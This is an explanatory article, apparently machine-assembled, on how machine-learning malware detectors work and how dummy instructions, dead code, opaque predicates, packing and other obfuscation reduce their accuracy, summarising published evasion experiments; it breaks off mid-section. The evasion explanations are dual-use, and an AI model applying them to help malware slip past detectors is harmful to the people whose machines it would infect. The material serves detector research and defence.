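# How well machine-learning malware detectors withstand dummy instructions and code obfuscation, and which features resist evasion

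## What a malware detector measures and what it means to evade it

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, locking files for ransom, or giving an intruder control of a computer. A malware detector examines a program and classifies it as malicious or harmless, preferably before anyone runs it. Commercial antivirus products combine several methods. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public dataset of 3.2 million files for training and testing detectors, lists three methods used by the roughly 70 products on the scanning service VirusTotal: fixed patterns taken from known malware, rules of thumb, and machine learning.

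A machine-learning malware detector is a statistical model trained on many files already labeled malicious or harmless. It learns to separate the two by their measurable properties, called features, such as a file's size or how often a certain instruction occurs in it. Evasion means changing a malicious program's features, without breaking what the program does, so that the detector labels it harmless. An attacker who can make such changes may be able to evade the detector.

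### From fixed signatures to learned detectors

Malware that changes its appearance predates machine-learning detectors. The earliest file viruses spread exact copies of themselves, which made them easy to find. An analyst chose a sequence of bytes, called a signature, that occurred in every copy of a virus and, ideally, in no other program. The scanner then searched each file for that signature. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, called the first antivirus products "glorified string-searching programs".

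Virus writers responded by encrypting their viruses. An encrypted virus stores its body in scrambled form, under a new key in each copy, next to a short routine that unscrambles it when the program runs. Only the routine stays the same, so scanners began to search for that instead. Most such routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was often enough to recognise them. But the routines were compact, so their signatures were short, and a harmless program could contain the same few bytes by accident. Nachenberg was already complaining about the time and money people spent checking false alarms.

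A polymorphic virus carries a mutation engine that writes a new decryption routine for every copy, with different instructions but the same effect, so even the routine is no longer constant. Antivirus companies responded with emulation. The scanner runs the suspect file in a simulated computer until the virus decrypts itself, then searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature, since the decrypted body has not changed. A scanner cannot spend minutes on every harmless file, so it has to stop at some point, and some viruses padded their decryption routines with "do-nothing" instructions that could outlast the emulation. These were early dummy instructions, which are added instructions that leave a program's results unchanged.

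Metamorphic viruses went further and rewrote their whole body. Ször and Ferrie explain in *Hunting For Metamorphic* that these viruses have no decryption routine and no constant core. In one of their examples, Win32/Ghost only shuffled the order of its ten subroutines, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements, but a search string could still find it. In another, the Zperm family kept adding and removing jumps and filler instructions throughout its code, so no search string would match it reliably in the file or in memory.

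Signatures also have a more basic limit, because an analyst must see the malware before writing one. By 2001 Schultz and colleagues were training models on imported functions, text strings and byte sequences to try to catch unfamiliar malware. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (Vieira, Vitorino et al., 2026) reports that Schultz's team caught 97% of malware and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless programs. Other researchers later used statistics of short byte sequences and, by 2018, neural networks that take the whole file as input. Signatures remain in use alongside these methods because they are fast and rarely raise false alarms.

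### One program on its way to a verdict

Suppose an e-mail attachment is a Windows ransomware program that encrypts each of the user's documents and demands payment. A malware detector first needs something to measure.

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Every Windows program file opens with headers that contain information such as the sizes of its parts and the outside functions it uses. Machine code follows the headers, and a disassembler translates it into readable instructions. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no damage, and records what happens.

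Either way, the next step is to extract features, and these come in a few large families.

The simplest features are raw bytes. A file is a sequence of numbers from 0 to 255, which a neural network can process directly, without disassembly. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes a current detector of this type that takes in 50,000 bytes per file.

The next level up is the opcode, the part of a machine instruction that names the operation, such as "push" or "call", without the data it works on. Detectors count single opcodes or n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring opcodes. The ransomware's encryption loop would show up as many arithmetic opcodes. The number of possible runs is large. *Malware Classification Using Static Disassembly and Machine Learning* (Chen, Brophy and Ward, 2022) extracted 1,408,515 runs of four opcodes from 10,868 malware samples and kept only the 5,000 most frequent.

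An API call is a program's request to run a function that the operating system or a system library provides. The ransomware has to call Windows functions to list folders and to open, read and write files. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes the list of imported functions as particularly informative among static features, because it reveals which operating system services a program is built to use. A sandbox can also record the calls themselves, in the order they occur.

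Graphs describe how the parts of a program connect. A control-flow graph shows the blocks of instructions within functions and the jumps between them. In a function call graph, the nodes are functions and the edges show which function calls which. For example, a function that walks through the folders might call another that encrypts a file. A model needs the graph converted into numbers, and *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis* (2025), a survey, treats the methods that learn to do this as a separate family.

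Many detectors combine several families of features. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) introduced a dataset that became a standard for static detection. Its software turned each file into 2,351 numbers covering its size, headers, imported functions, byte frequencies, text strings and more. (The 2025 version has 2,568.) The model was a set of 100 decision trees. Each tree compares some of these numbers with set values, follows a branch after each comparison, and ends in an amount that is added to a total. The total is converted to a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the file more closely resembles the malware in the training data.

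### What each kind of analysis misses

Static analysis is quick and can in principle cover all the code in a file, including code that runs on only one day of the year. It is less effective when a program hides its code or functions. Packing stores a program compressed or encrypted and restores it in memory when it runs, so a disassembler run on the stored file finds little of use. Obfuscation rewrites a program to make it harder to analyse without changing its behaviour, and can cause a disassembler to produce incorrect output. A program can also keep a system function out of its import list by looking it up while running.

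Static analysis can also make the opposite error by finding paths that may never occur when the program runs, as *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) points out. No general method can eliminate these errors completely. Anderson and Roth recall the old result that static detection is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every possible program.

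Chen and colleagues tried to recover sequences of API calls from disassembled code and used runs of four calls to sort malware into nine families. Accuracy never rose above 57.96%. On the same samples, forty coarse numbers, such as the sizes of the file's sections and the libraries it imports, reached 99.40%. Call sequences work well when a sandbox records them, but the disassembly did not give the true order. To judge a feature, one therefore needs to know how the detector obtains it as well as what it is.

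Dynamic analysis gets around packing because a packed program must unpack itself to run. But it is slow and resource-intensive, and it records only what happens during the minutes of observation. If ransomware waits for a date or a command from its owner, the record may contain nothing suspicious. Many malware families also check for a sandbox and behave differently when they find one, as *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) notes. The usefulness of a recording therefore depends on how closely the sandbox resembles a real user's machine.

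### The threshold and the price of false alarms

The detector flags every file that scores above a chosen threshold. The threshold is usually set to keep the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless programs wrongly flagged, at a tolerable level. In Anderson and Roth's model, a threshold of 0.871 kept this rate below 0.1%.

At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector flags 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless files, and at 0.1% it flags 100. That difference is very large for a company whose staff must investigate each alarm or whose software blocks flagged programs outright.

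The stricter limit lowers the detection rate because the scores of harmless and malicious programs overlap. Some harmless programs, such as installers, may look rather like malware, and some malware looks fairly ordinary. The threshold has to rise to avoid flagging 900 of those 1,000 harmless files, so malware that scored between the old and new thresholds goes undetected. The best detector that Vieira and colleagues trained on two standard datasets caught 97.50% of malware at a 1% false positive rate and 91.25% at 0.1%. Out of 10,000 malicious files, it would miss 250 at the 1% rate and 875 at the 0.1% rate.

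The stricter setting may still be the better choice, because most files that people open are harmless. If there are 100 malicious files among those 100,000 harmless ones, the looser setting gives about 97 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, while the stricter setting gives about 91 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Joyce and colleagues write that many detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%, although the headline figure for their baseline model, 94.48% of malware detected, is for a rate of 1%.

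Published accuracy figures can hide all this. The detector in *Bytes to Threats* reached 98.35% accuracy, but it flagged 253 of 13,022 harmless files, a false positive rate of 1.94%. At that rate it would flag about 1,940 of every 100,000 harmless files. Very low rates are also hard to measure on a test set of that size, since 0.1% of 13,022 is 13 files and a few chance errors would shift the result. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) adds that many studies chose the threshold using the same files they then tested on. In real use nobody has those files in advance, so the actual false positive rate can differ from the intended one.

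A higher threshold also makes a detector easier to evade, because an attacker doesn't have to lower a program's score as far to get below it. Comparing two detectors under attack is fair only if they raise false alarms at about the same rate. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 30 Windows detectors, therefore set the threshold at a 1% false positive rate wherever the detector's design allowed it.

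### When a missed program counts as evasion

An attack evades a malware detector if it changes the verdict from malicious to harmless while preserving the malicious behaviour. Ransomware that gets past the detector but then crashes therefore does not count as evasion. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that use API calls, explicitly counts an attack as successful only if the program keeps its original functionality.

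This makes programs harder to manipulate than images. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly and still have a picture, but small changes to a program's bytes will probably stop it from working. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that methods borrowed from continuous data such as images tend to produce examples that could not exist. Researchers therefore distinguish between feature-space and problem-space attacks. A feature-space attack alters the numbers that go into the model, whether or not any working program would produce them. A problem-space attack alters the program itself, which the detector then measures again. Only a problem-space attack shows that a piece of malware could evade the detector.

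Evasion is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of initially detected malware that the detector misses after an attacker alters it. If a detector catches 950 of 1,000 malicious programs, and 190 of those 950 evade it after alteration while still doing their work, the attack success rate is 190/950, or 20%. The 50 programs that the detector missed from the start are excluded because they needed no alteration to evade it. A single percentage doesn't show how much alteration was needed. Ponte and colleagues plot the share of altered malware that the detector still catches against the number of bytes that the attacker replaced or inserted.

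A malicious file that a detector misses has not necessarily evaded it. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged a month or more later. The set is useful for testing detectors on hard cases. It cannot be used to calculate an attack success rate, because there is no earlier, detected version of each file for comparison, and some of the files may just have been new.

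### What the attacker knows

How well an attack works depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the detector. In NIST's terminology, a white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including its training data, model design and settings. Few criminals know this much, but researchers study the case because it shows the worst that could happen. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the detector works and can only submit files and see the results. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and may know, for example, which features the detector uses but not the model behind them.

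Some black-box attackers can see the detector's scores, while others see only its verdicts. If a change lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.93, an attacker who sees scores learns that it helped, even though the file is still over the threshold. An attacker who sees only verdicts gets "malicious" both before and after the change, and can't tell that it helped. The black-box attacker in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) knows the type of features and can ask for scores, whereas the one in *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), which deals with real antivirus products, gets only a verdict on each file.

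An attacker who sees only a detector's verdicts can still use a transfer attack, as Vassilev and colleagues describe. The attacker trains a substitute model, develops the attack with full access to that model, and then tries the result on the real target. Whether the attack works there depends partly on how similar the two models are. A high attack success rate against a detector whose scores are visible to the attacker is therefore a warning about that detector, but much weaker evidence about a product that reveals only its verdict.

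## Dummy instructions, dead code and other kinds of obfuscation

Different ways of obfuscating a program affect different features of it. Most can be classified by whether any code they add runs and whether the original code is still visible to static analysis.

Obfuscation has to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. The classic definition of unchanged behaviour comes from *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997), written to help software companies keep rivals from copying their Java programs. Under this definition, whenever the original program would finish normally, the obfuscated version must also finish and produce the same output. Only behaviour that the user experiences counts, so the new version may create files or send messages over the internet if the user doesn't notice. It may also be slower or use more memory.

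### Added code that runs

The simplest instruction to add is the plain no-op, which tells the processor to do nothing and go on to the next instruction. A semantic no-op does some work but has no net effect on the program, for example because a later step reverses an earlier one. Park, Khan and Yener (2019), in *Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation*, group both under "dummy code insertion". A plain no-op is easier to spot because it is recognisable by itself. Recognising a semantic no-op often requires reading the code around it, because a changed value matters only if later code uses it.

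Even a plain no-op is not always suspicious. Compilers for ordinary PCs insert them to align code in memory, so benign Windows programs contain many. But in *Can You See me?*, Soi, Maiorca and colleagues (2023) know of no plain no-ops that occur naturally in Android apps, so they treat them there as a clear sign of tampering.

An attacker can also add a function that does nothing. The program calls it and then continues as before. This changes the program more than a no-op does, because it adds a node and at least one edge to the function call graph.

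Soi and colleagues propose a score from 0 to 1 for how easily an analyst could spot such additions. It combines how artificial the added lines look, how much work it takes to follow them, and whether they use variables from the original code. Three plain no-ops score 1. Lines that use several of the program's own variables score lower, because the analyst has to trace those values before deleting anything. Soi and colleagues chose the weights by judgement, so the score is better for ranking alterations than for predicting how often analysts would catch them.

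### Added code that never runs

Dead code, in the narrow sense, is added code that never runs. It may be a function that nothing calls or a block behind a condition that is never true. The program still checks the condition but always skips the block. Static analysis has to include both branches of the condition in the control-flow graph unless it can determine that one is impossible.

A condition of this kind is what Collberg and colleagues named an opaque predicate, a test whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance but an analyst finds hard to deduce. Other opaque predicates are always true. Collberg and colleagues grade these tests by how much of the program an analyst must examine to deduce the outcome. A "trivial" one can be deduced from a single block of instructions, while a "weak" one requires analysis of the whole function. Stronger ones involve several functions, or parts of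 the program that run at the same time.

The grading is necessary because the amount of added code alone is a poor measure of obfuscation. Collberg and colleagues define the potency of an alteration as E(P′)/E(P) − 1, where E measures complexity, P is the original program and P′ is the altered one. If E is the number of instructions, growing a program from 1,000 to 1,500 instructions gives a potency of 0.5. But an automatic tool might quickly delete all 500 additions. Collberg and colleagues therefore also measure resilience, which is how well an alteration withstands such a tool, and cost, which is the extra time and memory the altered program needs.

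Both measures concern people and tools that analyze a program to work out what it does. A statistical detector may classify the program without this analysis, so added code that would hardly delay an analyst can still affect detection by changing the program's opcode counts.

Terminology varies between sources. In MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, the junk code entry under *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2025) covers both code that never runs and code that runs without effect, and it gives the no-op as an example of dead code. Soi and colleagues first reserve "junk code" for code that runs, but later apply the term to a function that nothing calls. So when a paper reports that "junk code" fooled a detector, it is worth checking whether the code ran. MITRE ATT&CK has a separate entry for binary padding, which adds meaningless data rather than code to a file.

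### Rearranging, renaming and hiding the original

Reordering moves parts of a program around without changing what they do. The Win32/Ghost virus used reordering alone, shuffling its ten subroutines. Moving pieces within a function may require extra jumps, which the program executes to run the pieces in the right order.

Renaming replaces meaningful names, such as those of functions and variables, with meaningless ones. It adds no work at run time, and nobody can recover the original names from the altered program because it no longer contains them. Renaming matters most on Android, where apps normally keep such names, while compiled Windows programs have usually lost their internal names already. A developer can't simply rename operating system functions, because the program needs their real names to find them.

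String encryption scrambles the text inside a program, such as web addresses and messages, and adds a routine that restores each piece when the program uses it. This hides the text but leaves the instructions visible.

Reflection lets a program choose a function by name at run time. The call is visible in the code, but the function's name may not exist until the call is made, particularly if the program also encrypts its strings. Dong, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques*, built a tool that tries to identify the targets of these calls without running the app. The tool identified 65.7% of the targets in apps from Google Play but only 27.1% in malware, where decryption routines produced most of the names.

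Packing hides the most, because static analysis sees mainly the wrapper that unpacks the program.

The table lists the features that each of these alterations can disturb, but it does not show how much a given detector's performance will drop.

| Alteration | Does added code run? | Is the original code still visible to static analysis? | Features it can disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain no-op | Yes | Yes | Raw bytes and opcodes |
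| Semantic no-op | Yes | Yes | Raw bytes and opcodes |
| Added function that does nothing | Yes | Yes | Raw bytes, opcodes and the function call graph |
| Added API call with no useful effect | Yes | Yes | Raw bytes, opcodes, imported functions and recorded API calls |
| Dead code behind a never-true condition | No, only the condition does | Yes, mixed with false paths | Raw bytes, opcodes and the control-flow graph; also imports and the function call graph if the dead code contains calls |
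| Reordering | Only the extra jumps, if any | Yes, in a different order | Raw bytes and opcode n-grams; the control-flow graph if it adds jumps |
| Renaming | Nothing added | Yes, apart from the names | Raw bytes, text strings and names |
| String encryption | Yes, the decryption routine | Yes, but not the text | Text strings and raw bytes; to a lesser extent opcodes and graphs |
| Reflection | Yes, the lookup | Yes, but perhaps not the targets of calls | API calls found by static analysis and the function call graph |
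| Packing | Yes, the unpacking routine | No | Nearly all static features |

Real malware mixes these techniques. *LOOP*, a 2015 paper by Ming, Xu and colleagues on finding opaque predicates, notes that obfuscators readily combine such predicates with junk code. It describes earlier detection methods as either designed for one specific problem or prone to error.

### Two borderline cases

Suppose the ransomware requests the current time from Windows and discards the result. The call runs, so it isn't dead code. It is a dummy instruction because it doesn't change the program's results, and the altered program meets Collberg's definition. Unlike pointless arithmetic, though, the call reaches the operating system, where a sandbox can record it. MITRE ATT&CK lists an actual malware program, ZeroT, that has dummy API calls between its real instructions.

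A call that has a lasting effect is harder to classify. A program that creates an empty file in an obscure folder still meets Collberg's definition because the user notices nothing, even though the disk has changed. Its behaviour has changed if the test is identical system activity, but not if the test is only whether the ransomware still encrypts documents. In a study of detectors that use API calls, the choice of test determines which alterations count as legitimate.

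Some versions of the malware StrelaStealer contain a large number of mathematical operations that have no effect on the program's results. According to MITRE ATT&CK, these make the file larger and slow the program down to evade sandboxes.

The other borderline case is unused code in benign software. A developer who needs three functions from a library may ship all 200, and the other 197 never run. Code for old features also remains when nobody removes it. Software engineers often call this dead code too, but it falls outside the narrow definition because nobody added it to alter an existing program. Its bytes may look exactly like those of deliberately inserted code, so a detector that treated every unreachable function as evidence of evasion would flag many benign programs.

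### Why dead code cannot always be recognised

Scanners can defend against added dead code by removing some of it. Removing all of it would make adding it useless to attackers, but no scanner can do this perfectly for every program. It would have to determine whether a program can ever reach a given piece of code, and that problem is undecidable, as is static detection in general.

No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every point in it, whether the program can reach that point. If such a procedure existed, it could also determine whether any given program eventually finishes. Someone could add a last instruction that runs only after everything else in the program has finished, then use the procedure to check whether the program can reach it. The program reaches that instruction if and only if it would have finished without it. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no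 procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

Many cases are still easy, and compilers routinely delete code they can show is unreachable. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is finite, so one could in principle check every possible state, but even a single kilobyte has 2^8192 of them.

Running the program doesn't settle whether a piece of code is dead either, unless a run reaches the code and so proves that it isn't. Even a thousand runs that miss it prove very little. If ransomware waits for a certain date, its encryption routine will look like dead code in every recording made before then. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, a 2017 review by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, lists detecting such triggered behaviour among the field's undecidable problems, along with detecting viruses, detecting that a program is unpacking itself, and matching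 a program against templates of malicious behaviour.

### How far obfuscation can defeat static analysis

Undecidability guarantees that every analyser will fail on some programs, but not that an attacker can easily produce one. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda examined how easily attackers can do so in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007).

Moser and colleagues studied a then-new type of detector that looked for what code did rather than for exact instructions. For example, it could look for code that located its own file and copied it elsewhere, as a worm does. Register changes and filler instructions made little difference to this detector, but it had to work out certain values in the program, including where each jump leads, which system function a call refers to, and whether two calls use the same piece of data. The researchers replaced these values with code that always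 computes the right number when run, but whose result static analysis can't easily predict.

They tested this on three worms (two variants of MyDoom and one of Klez) after checking that the altered worms still worked. A research detector that had recognised all three originals missed every altered version. Its disassembler could no longer follow the jumps and produced mostly wrong output. Even without that problem, the detector couldn't identify which library functions the worms were calling.

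Of four commercial scanners, Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three altered worms, while McAfee and AntiVir each still caught two. McAfee and AntiVir were partly matching bytes in the worms' data, which the alteration had not changed. This cruder method therefore worked better here, although Moser and colleagues point out that an attacker could easily encrypt the data too.

Linux programs altered by the same process contained on average 237% more code, and those that did heavy computation took about 50% longer to run. Of 774 Linux programs, 11 crashed afterwards. These drawbacks would deter few malware authors, since their programs run on other people's computers.

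Results from three worms show that such evasion is possible, but not how often it would succeed. To get a more general result, Moser and colleagues tied the hidden values to an NP-hard logic problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. A static analyser has to solve the problem to find the exact value, but the program computes that value when it runs, and many obfuscations then stop working. The researchers concluded that dynamic analysis is "a necessary complement" to static detection.

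Sheridan and Sherr, in *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis*, weaken the theoretical argument by pointing out that NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and that computer-generated problems may be easy. They repair it with a version that provably takes exponential time to defeat, at least for an analyser that keeps every path until it has formally proved the path impossible.

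Sheridan and Sherr then argued that their own proof has little practical value, because a malware detector doesn't need certainty. It can check whether a condition looks like an artificial puzzle of this type and, if so, treat the branch as one the program never takes. They calculate that, under their assumptions, the chance of wrongly removing a branch that the program might take is below six in a million. They suspect that all similar schemes have the same weakness but have not proved it.

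This objection seems correct but incomplete. A machine-learning detector works with probabilities and accepts some errors, so it can still work when perfect analysis is impossible. Moser and colleagues found a practical problem that is more serious for such a detector. If the disassembler produces wrong output, the detector receives wrong opcodes and graphs, and tolerating some errors will not restore the missing information.

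### Obfuscation in honest software

Moser and colleagues warned that flagging every program that shows signs of obfuscation would cause false alarms, because honest developers obfuscate their code too. They had considered the approach because their own altered programs looked quite odd.

Developers of legitimate Android apps have good reason to obfuscate their code. Apps are easy to turn back into readable code, and thieves copy them, replace the advertising or add malware, and publish the result. Google's standard development kit includes a free tool, ProGuard, that renames identifiers. Developers also use ready-made libraries, many of which come already obfuscated.

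Obfuscation statistics depend heavily on whether they count libraries. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Obfuscation Use in Google Play*, Wermke, Reaves and colleagues (2018) examined about 1.7 million free apps and found renamed code in 64.51% of them. Only 24.92% of the apps were obfuscated by their own developers, though the share was about half among apps with more than 10 million downloads. Some of the other developers may have tried and failed. When Wermke and colleagues asked 70 developers to obfuscate sample apps with ProGuard, 78% failed at the more realistic task.

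Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2025) give more recent figures in *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store*. They trained a classifier to recognise obfuscation and ran it on 548,967 apps last updated between 2016 and 2023. It classified 56.25% of all the apps as obfuscated, along with about 66% of those from 2023, about 93% of the 1,000 top-ranked apps and 80% of casino games. The classifier was right for 87% to 92% of apps in three sets it had not seen before, so these results are probably broadly accurate.

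Their breakdown by technique is less convincing. They report that 81.04% of the obfuscated apps had altered control flow, but also that 40.92% used ProGuard, which they say can't alter control flow. That leaves at most 59.08% that used some other tool. Obfuscated libraries, combinations of tools or classification errors might explain part of the difference.

To know whether obfuscation is evidence of malice, one also has to know how common it is in malware. Dong and colleagues compared 22,280 malware samples from 2016 and 2017 with 92,280 apps from Google Play and six Chinese app stores. Renaming occurred in 63.5% of the malware, slightly less than in the apps from the Chinese stores. Reflection was about equally common in malware and in honest apps, which mostly used it for ordinary purposes such as supporting older versions of Android. Neither technique would help much to tell the two groups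 apart. (Some of the "malware" may also have been harmless apps with a suspicious advertising library, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge.)

String encryption may be a much better clue to malware, but the evidence conflicts. Dong and colleagues found it in malware but in almost no honest apps, while Niroshan and colleagues report it in more than 60% of obfuscated Google Play apps from about the same period. These findings are probably not both right. The two teams trained their classifiers on different obfuscation tools and measured different properties of the text, and neither knew which apps in the store actually encrypted their strings. Treating encrypted strings as a sign of malware would be risky until someone resolves the disagreement.

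## Why added instructions disturb opcode and signature features

How much dummy instructions disturb a detector depends on how it turns a program's instructions into numbers.

### Nine instructions and one no-op

Many opcode detectors use frequencies. The frequency of an n-gram g in a program is

f(g) = c(g) / Σ c(h)

where c(g) is the number of times g occurs, and the sum runs over all n-grams h of the same length in the program.

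*Deceiving Portable Executable Malware Classifiers into Targeted Misclassification with Practical Adversarial Samples* (Kucuk and Yan, 2020) illustrates this with the first nine instructions of a Windows malware sample, whose opcodes are push, mov, sub, push, xor, xor, call, test and jz. "Push" occurs twice, so its frequency is 2/9, or about 22%. The nine opcodes form eight bigrams (neighbouring pairs), each with a frequency of 1/8.

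Suppose someone adds a no-op between "sub" and the second "push". The program now has ten opcodes instead of nine, so the frequency of "push" falls from 2/9 to 2/10. Two new pairs, "sub, no-op" and "no-op, push", replace the pair "sub, push". The frequency of each of the other seven pairs falls from 1/8 to 1/9.

Longer runs suffer more, because more of them span the point where the no-op went in:

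| Run length | Runs before | Runs cut | New runs | Runs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

An instruction added away from the ends of a program breaks n − 1 of the existing runs of n instructions (n-grams) and creates n new ones. In a sequence of nine instructions, an addition near the middle breaks one of the eight pairs but three of the six runs of four. Longer n-grams describe the code more specifically but are easier to break.

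Even a small drop in an opcode's frequency can change a verdict. If a decision tree checks whether "push" makes up more than 21% of the opcodes, and added instructions lower its share below that threshold, the altered program follows a different branch from the original. But in a program of 10,000 instructions, adding one no-op lowers a frequency of 20% only to 19.998%. Changing the frequencies in a large program substantially takes many added instructions. If the code grows by a tenth, the frequency of every original opcode falls by about 9%.

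Shabtai, Moskovitch and colleagues (2012) defined frequency differently in *Detecting unknown malicious code by applying classification techniques on OpCode patterns*, dividing each n-gram's count by that of the most common n-gram in the file. By that measure, "push" scores 2/2 both before and after the no-op is added. Adding no-ops would lower other opcodes' scores only once the no-op became the most common opcode.

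Some detectors record only whether an n-gram occurs. Dilution does not affect these features, and splitting an n-gram changes its feature only if no other occurrence remains. A whole program probably contains "sub, push" somewhere else. Added code can still introduce new n-grams.

The effect also depends on what kind of code is added. No-ops mainly dilute opcode frequencies, while code from harmless programs makes them more like those of harmless software. If an opcode makes up 4% of a malicious program and 2% of some harmless code, mixing the two in equal amounts gives 3%. *Metamorphic Malware Detection Using Linear Discriminant Analysis and Graph Similarity* (2018) describes an earlier detector, based on a statistical model of opcode sequences, that became inaccurate when researchers added dead code from harmless files. *Hidden Markov Models with Random Restarts vs Boosting for Malware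 Detection* (2023) simulated this by inserting harmless opcode sequences equal to 10%, 50% and 100% of the malware's code. This was a feature-space test, which altered the extracted sequences and not the programs.

### Why byte signatures break

A byte signature, like a very long n-gram, matches only if every byte is in place, so one instruction added inside that sequence breaks the match.

An instruction added elsewhere in the file can also break a byte signature, because it may shift the code that follows and change the bytes that encode addresses and jump lengths. Opcode features don't have this problem because they leave out the data each instruction works on. Shabtai and colleagues left out this data partly because the same malicious code can sit at different addresses in different files.

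Signature writers can use wildcards, which match any byte. A wildcard over an address allows for shifted code, and a gap of variable length allows for added instructions, as long as they fit in the gap. But the more variation a signature allows, the more likely it is to match a harmless program.

Signatures can also depend on position. Li, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection*, cite a finding that over 93% of hand-written rules for recognising packed programs check only specific addresses. They tested two signature-based tools on 13,553 malware samples whose packed data looked less random than usual. One tool recognised 3.5% of these samples as packed, compared with 69% of programs from ordinary packers. The other recognised 1.0% and 88%. Neither wrongly flagged any of 9,828 unpacked programs. The tools detect packing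 rather than malware, and they missed samples because the data was disguised, so the figures show how narrow signatures can be but don't measure the effect of dummy instructions.

### Why opcodes looked promising

Shabtai and colleagues borrowed their method from software that sorts documents by topic. They compared bytes to letters and opcodes to words, so they expected opcodes to carry more of a program's meaning. They collected 7,688 malicious and 22,735 harmless Windows files and tried 1,152 combinations of settings.

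Pairs of opcodes worked best on average. With 300 pairs as features, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) classified about 95% of files correctly. It caught 84% of malware and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless files. This was slightly better than earlier results with byte n-grams.

The disassembler could not process about a quarter of the malware, mostly because it was packed or compressed, so Shabtai and colleagues left those files out of the test. To see how the detectors aged, they trained them on files up to a certain year and tested them on later ones. Accuracy fell markedly on files from 2007, possibly because new types of malware had appeared. Nobody had altered the test files to evade these detectors.

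Kang, Yerima and colleagues (2016) point out another advantage of opcodes on Android in *N-gram Opcode Analysis for Android Malware Detection*. A program could extract opcode n-grams automatically, whereas detectors using API calls often relied on experts to pick the interesting calls. Their best detector reached an F-measure of 98% on 2,520 apps, half of them malicious. (The F-measure combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) Recording only whether an n-gram appeared worked about as well as counting how often it appeared.

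A much larger comparison in *Investigating Feature and Model Importance in Android Malware Detection* supports this. Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2023) rebuilt 18 earlier detectors and tested them on 124,000 apps, mostly from 2019 to 2021. Their best opcode model, which used only the presence of n-grams, was 97.3% accurate. The best model using opcode frequencies reached 96.5%, and the best using API calls reached 97.0%. A designer could therefore avoid dilution by using presence instead of frequency, without losing accuracy on these apps.

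Opcodes and API calls scored almost the same on unmodified apps, but one may still be easier to evade than the other. The test did not penalize detectors for relying on features that an attacker could easily change. Many studies still run only this kind of test. *OpCode-Based Malware Classification Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques* (2025) lists comparing several models on single opcodes and opcode pairs among its aims, but not testing them on deliberately altered malware.

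### Dummy code against five classifiers

Park and colleagues did alter the malware. They mainly targeted neural networks that treat a file as a greyscale image, with one pixel per byte. These networks sorted malware into families, 25 in one dataset and nine in another.

One study used a list of 23 semantic no-ops and compared inserting them at random with choosing them so that the resulting image came as close as possible to one that a network was known to misclassify. The researchers had full access to two of the networks when choosing the no-ops, then tested the same altered files on three other classifiers as a transfer attack.

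The table shows how often each classifier named the right family.

| Classifier | What it uses | Unaltered | Random no-ops | Chosen no-ops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple image network | Picture | 85.1% | 20–30% | 0% |
| LeNet5 | Picture | 86.6% | 20–30% | 0% |
| InceptionV3 | Picture | 86.1% | 40–50% | 27.0% |
| MalConv | Raw bytes | 99.0% | 80–90% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | Opcodes, 4-grams and picture features | 99.0% | 80–85% | 0% |

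Random no-ops harmed the image networks far more than the boosted trees, probably because each insertion moves every later pixel but changes opcode counts only slightly. The trees lost this advantage when Park and colleagues chose the no-ops carefully, even though they had not chosen them to target the trees.

Another test applied several kinds of obfuscation at random to malware and measured the accuracy of a classifier that combined many features and had won a Microsoft competition. Its accuracy was 98.6% on unaltered files and 88.0% after dummy code insertion. Shuffling whole subroutines barely affected it (98.5%), but rearranging instructions and linking them with extra jumps was more damaging than dummy code, reducing accuracy to 39.5%.

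Park and colleagues also tried adversarial training. Retraining the simple network once on altered malware raised its accuracy on new altered samples only from 6.5% to 7.8%, and InceptionV3 did worse after retraining.

These results are weaker evidence about detection than the zeros make them appear, because a classifier that puts a program in the wrong malware family has not labeled it harmless. The files in both collections also lacked complete headers, so Windows could not have run them as they were, and the claim that the altered programs would still work depends on the no-ops being harmless by design.

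### Junk code against an Android opcode detector

In *Evaluating Opcodes for Detection of Obfuscated Android Malware*, Khalid and Hussain (2022) tested a neural network that distinguishes malware from harmless apps by reading pairs of opcodes in order. It missed about 5% of unaltered malware.

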